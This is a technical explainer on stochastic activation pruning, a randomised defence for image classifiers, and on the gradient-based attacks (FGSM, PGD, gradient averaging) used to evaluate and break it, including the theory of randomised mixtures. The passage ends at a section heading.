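# Stochastic activation pruning: a random defence against adversarial examples and how it was broken

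## What are adversarial examples, and how is robustness to them measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too faint to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the typical case as one where people still see the original object but the classifier outputs a class the attacker chose. Researchers fooled linear spam filters this way in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently showed how to fool neural networks by following gradients.

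Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is one of the many defences that followed. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed switching off a random part of an already trained network each time it classifies an image, and reported large gains in accuracy under attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported breaking SAP with gradients averaged over several random draws. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) found that this attack had been run on a weakened copy of the defence and fails on the real one. However, a different attack cut accuracy to 0.1%. Following this dispute requires knowing what an attack computes and how researchers score it.

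### Layers, losses and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then passes every result through a simple non-linear function:

hⁱ = φⁱ(Wⁱ hⁱ⁻¹)

Here Wⁱ is the weight matrix of layer i and φⁱ is the non-linear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The layer outputs the numbers hⁱ, called its activations, which SAP prunes. The first layer receives the image x, and the last gives a probability for each class. Most results on SAP are for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers.

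The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x when the true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one entry per colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

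### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could simply swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any pixel, so an attacker may change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount.

The perturbation budget is given either in grey levels from 0 to 255 or as a fraction of that range. The SAP paper uses grey levels, written λ, and divides by 256 to get the fraction, ε. So λ = 8 is 0.03125, usually rounded to ε = 0.031, and λ = 4 is 0.0156, close to the 0.015 that Athalye and colleagues use as their smaller budget. Many later papers divide by 255, which gives the same rounded value for λ = 8. The SAP experiments go up to λ = 64, a quarter of the range, where the perturbation is plainly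 visible.

Researchers don't expect real attackers to respect such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the setting highly limited but defend it because the limit is precise enough to test against, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum, w·x, to explain how changes of only 3% per pixel can do harm. Suppose the sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, so for fixed ε and m the shift grows in proportion to n. With n = 3,072, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.031, numbers chosen only for illustration, the sum shifts by about 9.5. Random changes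 of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by less than 0.2. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for small changes to add up in this way, since designers favour nearly linear parts that are easy to train.

### One-step and iterative attacks

The argument leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. Close to x, changing the input by r raises the loss by roughly r·∇ₓJ. Each pixel value contributes its own term to that product, and the term is largest when the value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Hence

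x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range. The attack requires computing only one gradient. For logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with two classes, the formula gives exactly the worst change within the budget. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised such a classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the gradient at x describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and a full step of ε may leave that neighbourhood. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

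xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2. Four steps in one direction from the original image would already exhaust that budget, so the remaining steps serve to correct the course.

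Their own defended network, which they had trained on adversarial examples (a method called adversarial training), shows how much the choice of attack matters. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was never meant as a strong test and that nobody should rely on it alone.

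Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients would not do much better than PGD. However, the networks in those experiments were deterministic, so the gradient at a given point was always the same, whereas a random defence can make it change each time it is computed.

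### Targets, accuracy and success rates

Both formulas above describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, which is in principle harder, the attacker picks a class c in advance and tries to make the classifier output c. The update uses c in place of the true label and reverses the sign, so that each step lowers the loss for c. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as a dog classified as an aeroplane.

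The literature on SAP uses two measures of robustness. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attacker has changed them within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and a targeted attack then makes it assign 40 of them to the attacker's chosen class and 35 to other wrong classes, leaving 25 correct. The targeted success rate is 40%, but accuracy under attack is 25%. The targeted success rate therefore gives only an upper limit on accuracy, here 60%. Dhillon and Carlini report targeted success rates for the attacks that fell short and accuracy for the one that worked, so one cannot subtract those numbers from each other.

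The robustness of a random defence is harder to measure because the classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. One remedy is prediction averaging, which takes the mean output over many runs as the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong on all ten runs. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of independent runs would pass this test only about 35% of the time.

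Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on real robustness. A single working attack refutes a defence, so its designers would have to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend running several attacks on each image and counting the image as safe only if every attack fails.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 98 CIFAR-10 models built to withstand changes of 8/255. Their mean accuracy is 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. On unaltered images, its accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

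### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal and the budget cover the first two. Work on SAP assumes the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, that the enemy knows the algorithm, though keys can stay secret. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the weights and can at most submit images and see the network's answers.

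In the white-box setting, a defence's random draws act as a kind of secret key. The attacker knows the distribution they come from but not their values at test time. Carlini and colleagues allow this secret if the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers on every run meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output would not, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

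The attacker can run a private copy of the defended network any number of times, but cannot see the random draws the network will make when the attack is tested. Athalye and colleagues also do not artificially limit the attacker's computing time. In their view, a defence that lengthens an attack from one second to ten has not made the network more robust.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can make them fail by making the gradient useless, without removing a single adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They got around it by training a substitute model to imitate the defended one, computing adversarial examples on the substitute, and using them on the original. Using examples made on one model against another is called a transfer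 attack. In one test, on a handwritten-digit classifier trained on small perturbations, FGSM computed directly on the classifier succeeded on 10.12% of images. Examples from the substitute succeeded on 38.54%, which showed that the direct attack had missed adversarial examples that still existed.

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and they distinguish three forms.

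Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or causes numerical problems. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value usually leaves the row the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Without adversarial training, a network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against its designers' own attack. Accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth function while computing the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

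"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" classifies SAP as a defence with stochastic gradients, which vary because of randomness at test time. Each run uses a different random version of the network, and a gradient from one run belongs only to that version. The paper proposes estimating the attack direction by averaging gradients over several random draws.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes it equivalent to a very deep network. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass. Fifty factors of one half shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and fifty factors of two make it about 10¹⁵ times larger.

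Masking may be accidental, and a defence's designers can easily miss it. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attacker has strictly more options, so a worse result suggests that the search is stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. The figures from Mądry and colleagues, 56.1% falling to 45.8%, run in the healthy direction.
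- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Someone with full access can do everything that an outsider can. If the outsider wins, the extra information, chiefly the gradient, must be misleading, as with the digit classifier above.
- Attacks with no budget fall short of 100% success. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves a ten-class classifier guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a figure that can only reflect a failed attack.
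- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if 100,000 or so random tries turn up an example, a search with a working gradient should have found one first.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that is legal at ε = 0.015 is also legal at 0.031, so success should never fall as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should raise it considerably.

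*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still uses such checks. It compares white-box with black-box attacks and varies the attack strength to argue that its gains do not come from masking. Athalye and colleagues concede that the list may miss cases, so passing the checks does not prove that masking is absent. The second sign needs care when the defence is random. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the black-box attacks of the time, which estimate gradients from queries alone, tended to fail on randomised models as well. If such an attack does no better than PGD against a defence like SAP, both may have failed because of the randomness. A transfer attack from the undefended network is more informative, because the attacker computes the examples on a network with no randomness.

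## How does stochastic activation pruning work, and why was it expected to help?

SAP changes how a trained network runs without changing its weights. After each non-linear layer, SAP sets a random selection of the layer's activations to zero and enlarges the others before passing them all to the next layer. It makes a new random selection in every layer each time the network runs.

### One layer, step by step

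Take a layer with m activations h₁, …, hₘ. SAP first converts their sizes into probabilities that add up to one:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|

It then draws r times from the layer, with replacement, picking activation j with probability pⱼ each time. One draw misses activation j with probability 1 − pⱼ, and all r draws miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The keep probability is therefore

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

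An activation that comes up at least once survives, and SAP divides it by its keep probability. All the others become zero:

ĥⱼ = hⱼ / qⱼ if some draw picks j, and 0 otherwise

Coming up a second or third time makes no further difference.

Suppose four activations have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and SAP draws four times. Their sizes add up to 10, so the largest activation has a 40% chance of being picked on each draw. The probability that it is never picked is 0.6⁴ = 0.13, so SAP keeps it with probability 0.87. If SAP keeps it, its value becomes 4/0.87, or about 4.6.

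| Activation h | Chance per draw p | Keep probability q | Value if it survives h/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

If the four draws pick the first activation twice and the second and fourth once each, the next layer receives (4.6, 3.9, 0, 2.9). On average 2.6 of the four activations survive, and all four survive in only 6% of runs. An activation of zero is never drawn, so it stays zero. ReLU layers typically output many zeros, and all r draws then fall on the remaining activations.

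### What the scaling does

Dividing by the keep probability makes up for the runs in which an activation disappears. Its mean over many runs is

qⱼ · (hⱼ / qⱼ) + (1 − qⱼ) · 0 = hⱼ

so each activation keeps its expected value. Pollsters apply the same correction when they give extra weight to respondents from groups that seldom answer.

The correction has an odd effect on weak activations. When pⱼ is very small, qⱼ is close to r·pⱼ, so a survivor comes out at a size of about

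|hⱼ| / (r·pⱼ) = Σ|hₖ| / r

whatever its original size. In a layer whose sizes add up to 10, an activation of 0.01 survives four draws in only 0.4% of runs, but it then becomes 2.5. No survivor can be smaller than that, because qⱼ never exceeds r·pⱼ. When r equals m, the lower limit is the mean size of the layer's activations.

Because of SAP's scaling, a layer passes on even its weakest activations at full value on average, so on average SAP does not filter them out or remove the part of the perturbation they carry. Dhillon and colleagues also tested permanently zeroing all but the largest weights, but this gave no robustness. The attacker could compute the gradient of the thinned network, and the perturbation travelled through the remaining weights.

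In a purely linear network, the means would pass through each layer unchanged, so SAP's average output would equal the undefended model's output. Non-linear layers break this equality. Suppose one unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − 2h₃) from the four activations above. Without pruning, it outputs ReLU(4 − 4) = 0. With pruning, its input still averages zero, but in 38% of runs the first activation survives and the third does not, so the unit outputs 4.6. In all other runs it outputs zero, which makes its mean output about 1.8. ReLU removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, and a deep network has many such layers in a row.

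The claim that a pruned network still behaves much like the original therefore depends on experiments. With r = m, Dhillon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 83.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.8% without pruning.

### How many draws, and how many runs

With a single draw, only one of the four example activations survives, and its value is always 10, so hardly any information about the image gets through. With 40 draws, even the weakest activation survives in 98.5% of runs and becomes 1.015, so the layer does almost exactly what it did before. Using fewer draws therefore lowers accuracy, while using more brings back the undefended model. Dhillon and colleagues looked for a setting in between, where pruning reduces accuracy only slightly but leaves enough randomness to hinder an attacker.

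The recommended setting, which the SAP paper calls SAP-100, sets the number of draws to 100% of the number of activations in the layer (r = m). If all the activations in a large layer had the same size, each would survive with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Unequal sizes, including zeros from ReLU, lower the average share that survives.

One run at this setting is noisy, so Dhillon and colleagues made prediction averaging part of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini used 100 passes in their corrected version. Averaging 100 independent runs cuts the standard deviation of the output to a tenth, but it does not remove the systematic error from non-linear layers. The unit in the example above still averages 1.8 instead of 0, however many runs are averaged. Averaging 100 runs also takes about 100 times as much computation per classification. The 2018 re-implementation left out this step and doubled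 r to recover the lost accuracy, a mistake discussed in a later section.

### How SAP differs from dropout

Dropout, a common training technique since 2014, also zeroes random activations and rescales the rest. It gives every activation in a layer the same chance of being kept, whereas SAP is more likely to keep large ones. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. SAP operates after training, when the network is in use.

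The example shows that SAP, by favouring large activations, disturbs the input to the next layer less than dropout does for the same amount of pruning. If dropout kept each of the four activations with probability 0.64, as many would survive on average as under SAP. But dropout would lose the activation of 4 in 36% of runs, whereas SAP loses it in 13%. The variances of the four outputs would add up to 16.8 under dropout, compared with 9.9 under SAP.

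This is why SAP can be added to a trained network without retraining. Training has fitted each layer's weights to the unpruned activations of the previous layer, and SAP stays fairly close to those values, both on average and in the large activations that usually contribute most. Size is only a rough guide to importance, since a large activation contributes little if the next layer gives it small weights, and SAP does not take those weights into account. Avoiding retraining was a considerable attraction, because adversarial training has to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, while SAP needs only a few extra lines of code. SAP can also be added to an adversarially trained network.

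Dhillon and colleagues also tried dropout as a defence. They added it to their trained network, and also trained new networks with dropout and left it on during testing. Neither gave much robustness. They suspected that training with dropout pushes all the pruned versions of a network towards the same function. If so, an attacker can easily find a perturbation that works on all of them, which is a danger for any random defence.

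### The game-theoretic argument

The SAP paper presents the contest between attacker and defender as a game. The defender chooses a policy π, a probability distribution over ways of changing the network, and the attacker chooses a policy ρ, a distribution over perturbations δ within the budget. The attacker tries to make the expected loss as large as possible, and the defender tries to keep that maximum as small as possible:

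min over π, max over ρ, of E[ J(M_p(θ), x + δ, y) ]

Here p is one random draw from the defender's policy and M_p(θ) is the resulting network. In SAP, p determines which activations survive. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who knows that a player always picks rock will always pick paper. A player who picks each move a third of the time loses only a third of the rounds, even to an opponent who knows the probabilities. Similarly, a white-box attacker on SAP knows the probabilities of keeping each activation but not which ones will be kept on a given run.

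Dhillon and colleagues point out that the optimal strategies in minimax games are in general mixed, and propose SAP as a mixed strategy. They write that a heavily pruned network has "more freedom to deceive the adversary".

Although some mixed strategy is optimal, others can be bad. A rock-paper-scissors player who always shows rock, but picks the hand at random, is randomising and still loses every round to paper. The SAP algorithm does not solve the minimax problem. It sets its probabilities from the sizes of the activations, and its scaling keeps each layer close, on average, to the undefended model, whose weaknesses the defence is meant to fix. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, remark that the SAP paper motivates its noise with game theory but offers only empirical results.

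The argument also applies equally to adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations, and to randomly pruning weights with SAP's formula, so it doesn't explain why SAP would work better than these methods. Dhillon and colleagues tried all three and found that none came close to SAP in their tests. They called the reason an open question.

### When a mixture beats its members

Later work has established when choosing a classifier at random helps. A mixture assigns a probability to each classifier in a set and uses those probabilities to pick one at random every time it classifies an image. SAP without prediction averaging is a mixture of an enormous number of classifiers, one for each pattern of surviving activations. A single classifier's adversarial risk is one minus its accuracy under an ideal attack. A mixture's adversarial risk is its average probability of error across images under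 such an attack.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove an exact formula:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

The gap is named after matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. At a given image, the gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that the attacker can fool with a single perturbation. Suppose a mixture has ten equally likely members. The attacker can fool eight of them individually, but no single perturbation fools more than five. The gap is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The mixture gets the attacked image wrong half the time, but it would be wrong 80% of the time if the attacker could tailor the perturbation to the member being used.

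The gap can be as large as 1. In one of the paper's examples, the data consist of a single point, and each member is a classifier whose straight boundary just touches the circle of radius ε around that point. The attacker can fool any one member by moving the point to where that member's boundary touches the circle, so every member has a risk of 1. But each boundary touches the circle at a different place, and the attacker must choose where to move the point without knowing which member will run. The mixture therefore has a risk of 0.

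In another example, the boundaries are parallel. A perturbation that crosses the farthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones, so the gap is zero. The mixture's risk is then the average of its members' risks, and the defender would do at least as well using the best member alone. In general, a mixture beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and their lowest risk.

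For two classifiers the condition is easy to use. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write η₁ and η₂ for the two risks and P for the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both at once. Random choice helps exactly when P is greater than |η₁ − η₂|. The best probabilities are then always one half each, and the resulting risk is

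½ (η₁ + η₂ − P)

With risks of 0.5 and 0.6 and P = 0.2, the mixture has a risk of 0.45, lower than either classifier alone. With P = 0.05, the formula gives 0.525, which is higher than 0.5, so the defender should use only the better classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that a large P is very difficult to achieve in practice because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one network to another.

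### Do SAP's variants have different weaknesses?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no resistance to a strong attack. The one Pinot and colleagues trained had 0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.031. If SAP's pruned variants are each about as weak, their average risk is close to 1, and the mixture's accuracy under attack roughly equals the matching penny gap. The case for SAP as a mixed strategy then depends entirely on perturbations that fool some variants but not others.

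The gap is likely to be small because all the variants have the same weights, and the large activations, which affect the answer most, survive in most of them. A perturbation that pushes those activations in the wrong direction in the undefended model should do the same in most variants. Transfer of adversarial examples is a problem even for mixtures of separately trained networks, and SAP's variants have far more in common.

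In *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses*, Sharma (2021) takes a more favourable view and treats SAP as a way to get any number of different networks from one trained network, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train them separately. SAP also makes its random draw after the attacker has submitted the image, so the defender moves last. To show that diversity protects against attacks, Sharma trained several networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Under PGD, accuracy was 26.6% when the attacker used the target network itself, but 73.7% when the attacker used a network with different starting weights.

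That experiment is weak evidence about SAP, because SAP's variants all come from one set of starting weights and one training run. The attacks were also mild. Their budget of 0.03 applied to pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so it was at most 0.015 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Sharma also found that longer training made attacks succeed more easily, apparently because networks with different starting weights moved towards similar solutions. If separate networks become alike, pruned copies of a single network may not differ much either.

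### Mixtures designed for the purpose

Pinot and colleagues made the strongest theoretical case for randomising. They studied two-class problems in which the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each image altered or for how far it is moved. In this setting no pair of pure strategies is stable, because once the attacker has chosen the best attack on a fixed classifier, the defender can do better by switching to another. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and, with a small probability, a second one that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first.

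This approach is very different from SAP, because the second classifier is there to cover the weak points of the first. In the practical version, Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on adversarial examples against the first. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Two groups, one of them Dbouk and Shanbhag, independently broke this defence in 2022.

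Their later theory explains the failure. The second network alone fails on every attacked image, so its risk is 1. A mixture of two classifiers has a risk of at least half that of the weaker one, unless the stronger one alone has a lower risk than that. Since the two members have accuracies of 42% and 0%, the mixture's accuracy under an ideal attack cannot exceed 50%. The reported 55% was therefore a sign that the attack had been too weak.

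Random mixtures of networks can work when each network is robust on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained networks one after another, each on adversarial examples against the mixture so far, and tested the result with an attack designed for random mixtures. A mixture of five small networks reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 42.0% for a single adversarially trained network of the same size. Five networks that had been adversarially trained separately reached 45.8%. Randomising therefore brought a modest gain, most of which was available without trying to make the networks differ.

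### Could a deterministic classifier do as well?

A random mixture should be compared with fixed combinations of its members, such as a vote, as well as with each member alone. With only two classes, some fixed rule always does at least as well as the random classifier. To show this, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take any random classifier that outputs class 1 with probability h(x) and replace it with a deterministic one that outputs class 1 whenever h(x) exceeds a threshold α. The random classifier's risk is at least the average of the deterministic classifiers' risks over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one threshold gives a risk no higher than the random classifier's. For a mixture, the resulting rule is a weighted vote among the members. The theorem does not conflict with the result from Pinot and colleagues, because here the attacker faces no penalty.

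With more than two classes, a random classifier can have a lower risk under attack than the best deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five images, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. Any two neighbours are so close that the attacker can turn both into the same picture. A deterministic classifier must give that picture a single label, so it can protect at most one image of each neighbouring pair. It can therefore protect at most two of the five images, and its risk is at least 60%. A random classifier can give each shared picture either label with probability one half. It then classifies every image correctly under attack half the time, which lowers the risk to 50%. On specially constructed data, the advantage of the random classifier can come arbitrarily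 close to 50 percentage points.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem does not rule out a benefit from randomness. But the advantage in the ring example arises only if images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other. At ε = 0.031, pictures of a cat and a lorry would have to be within 16 grey levels of each other in every colour value of every pixel. If no such pairs exist, which seems likely for photographs, then some deterministic classifier is perfectly robust on those images and randomness cannot improve on it. Nobody knows how to train that classifier, so in practice randomness can help only by making better use of the imperfect networks people can train.

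Randomness can save computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared their mixture of four small networks with a leading deterministic method that runs four networks and combines their outputs. Accuracy under attack was almost the same (46.4% and 46.3%), but the mixture needs only a quarter of the computation because it runs one network per image.

SAP loses this saving by averaging predictions over many runs, which also weakens the game-theoretic argument. A mixed strategy protects the defender because the opponent cannot foresee the move. But the mean of 100 runs varies little, so an attacker with a private copy of the network can predict it well. As the number of runs grows, SAP approaches a fixed classifier, which is a pure strategy. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) contains a related result for classifiers that add random noise to the image. A majority vote over enough random draws,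 fixed in advance, can give a deterministic classifier almost as robust as the random one. If averaged SAP does withstand an attack, secrecy about the draws is unlikely to be the main reason. Either the averaged classifier has fewer adversarial examples than the undefended model, or the noise makes them harder to find.

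## What robustness did its authors report?

Dhillon and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a small, standard image classifier. They trained it normally for 150 passes through the data, and it then classified 89.8% of unaltered test images correctly. They inserted SAP after every ReLU layer, with no further training, and averaged the outputs of several runs to get its prediction. The perturbation budgets ranged from λ = 1, a change of one grey level, to λ = 64, at which every network did little better than guessing.

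Dhillon and colleagues tested their defence against a simulated attacker who had full access to the network and knew about the pruning. Since SAP produces a different gradient on every run, the attacker ran it many times on the same image and followed the mean gradient, a method called gradient averaging. They derived this attack from their game-theoretic model, in which an attacker who wants to raise the expected loss should move along the expected gradient. The attacker can't calculate that gradient exactly for SAP, but can estimate it by sampling.

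### One-step attacks

Most of the experiments used FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 runs. Perturbations of size λ = 1 and λ = 2, which people can hardly see, reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 66.3% and 56.4%. SAP with r = m kept accuracy at 78.5% and 72.7%, gains of 12.2 and 16.3 points. At λ = 4 the gain was 12.8 points.

SAP was also less accurate than the undefended model by 6.5 points on unaltered images and by 5.2 points at λ = 16. It went from improving accuracy to reducing it somewhere between 4 and 16 grey levels, a range that includes the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

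Dhillon and colleagues chose r = m because it did best in this test. With few draws, accuracy fell on unaltered images but rose under attack. Heavier pruning may have removed some adversarial examples, or it may just have made the gradients so noisy that 100 of them no longer gave a good estimate. Accuracy under a direct attack does not distinguish between these effects, so using it to choose r may favour noisy gradients.

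They also varied the number of gradients, up to 1,000 per image, and found that larger numbers lowered SAP's accuracy further. With 1,000 gradients, SAP still beat the undefended model at λ = 1 and 2. They made no such claim for λ = 4, so the gain of 12.8 points there may have disappeared. They did not report a point at which more gradients stopped helping the attacker, so the measured accuracy depends on the number of gradients used as well as on the defence.

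Attacks that used many gradients per image were slow. One gradient for a batch of 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so 100 gradients took about 0.6 hours and 1,000 took about 6 hours. At that rate, a one-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 11 hours with 100 gradients per image and more than four days with 1,000. An iterative attack needs fresh gradients at every step, so 20 steps with 100 gradients each would take about nine days.

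### Iterative attacks, direct and transferred

The iterative attack in the SAP paper is much smaller than that. It moves each pixel value by one grey level per step and takes λ steps, so only four even at λ = 4. Dhillon and colleagues ran it on the undefended model and on SAP, averaging ten gradients per step for SAP. They also tried a transfer attack from the undefended model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

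| Budget λ | Undefended model | SAP, attacked through its own gradients | SAP, attacked with examples from the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

SAP looks much stronger against the direct attack than against the transfer attack. With a budget of four grey levels, the direct attack lowers SAP's accuracy by only 6.6 points, leaving it 45.7 points above the undefended model. The transfer attack lowers it by 32.5 points and cuts that lead to 19.8 points.

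A transfer attack that beats the direct one is a warning sign of gradient masking, because anyone who has the defended network can also switch off the pruning and compute the transfer attack. Images that fooled SAP existed within the perturbation limit, but the attack using SAP's own gradients missed them. At λ = 4, this happened on at least 25.9% of the test images, which is the difference between SAP's accuracy under the two attacks.

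SAP's accuracy under an ideal attack at λ = 4 therefore cannot exceed 50.8%. It is probably lower, because the direct attack may have succeeded on some images that withstood the transfer attack. Given the two figures, the share of images on which both attacks fail could be anywhere from 27.5% to 50.8%.

Dhillon and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to iterative attacks being much noisier and more computationally demanding on SAP than on the undefended model. Their figures support this. At λ = 1 the iterative attack takes a single step, so it differs from the earlier FGSM attack only in using ten gradients instead of 100. SAP scored 82.0% against ten gradients and 78.5% against 100. The transfer attack, which needs only one gradient because the undefended model has no randomness, lowered the score to 75.2%.

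At λ = 2, SAP's accuracy was 80.2% against an attack with two steps of ten gradients each, and 72.7% against a single step with 100 gradients. An iterative attack doing worse than a one-step attack is another warning sign, though the whole difference here may be because the iterative attack used only a fifth as many gradients.

However, the attack failed because its gradients were noisy and slow to compute, which is no reason to think that SAP is robust. If ten gradients per step are too few to find the right direction, then the 76.7% figure mostly reflects the shortage of gradients. An attacker with more computing time or a cleaner source of gradients would do better.

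The iterative attack was also weak for reasons unrelated to randomness. The largest budget for which Dhillon and colleagues quote results, λ = 4, is half the usual one. The attack takes four steps of one grey level each, just enough to reach the edge of that budget. If a pixel value moves the wrong way once, it ends up two grey levels from where it started instead of four, and the attack has no steps left to correct it.

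The undefended model kept 31.0% accuracy at λ = 4, which shows that the attack was weak, since a strong one leaves an ordinary network with almost no accuracy at this budget. Athalye and colleagues cut a network with thermometer encoding to 1% at ε = 0.015 and judged this no measurable improvement over a standard model, although they used a larger network, so the comparison is rough. Dhillon and colleagues computed the examples they transferred to SAP on the undefended model, where the attack failed on nearly a third of the images. A better attack on that model might well have produced examples that fooled SAP more often, so even 50.8% is likely to overstate the defence's robustness.

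### Other ways of adding noise

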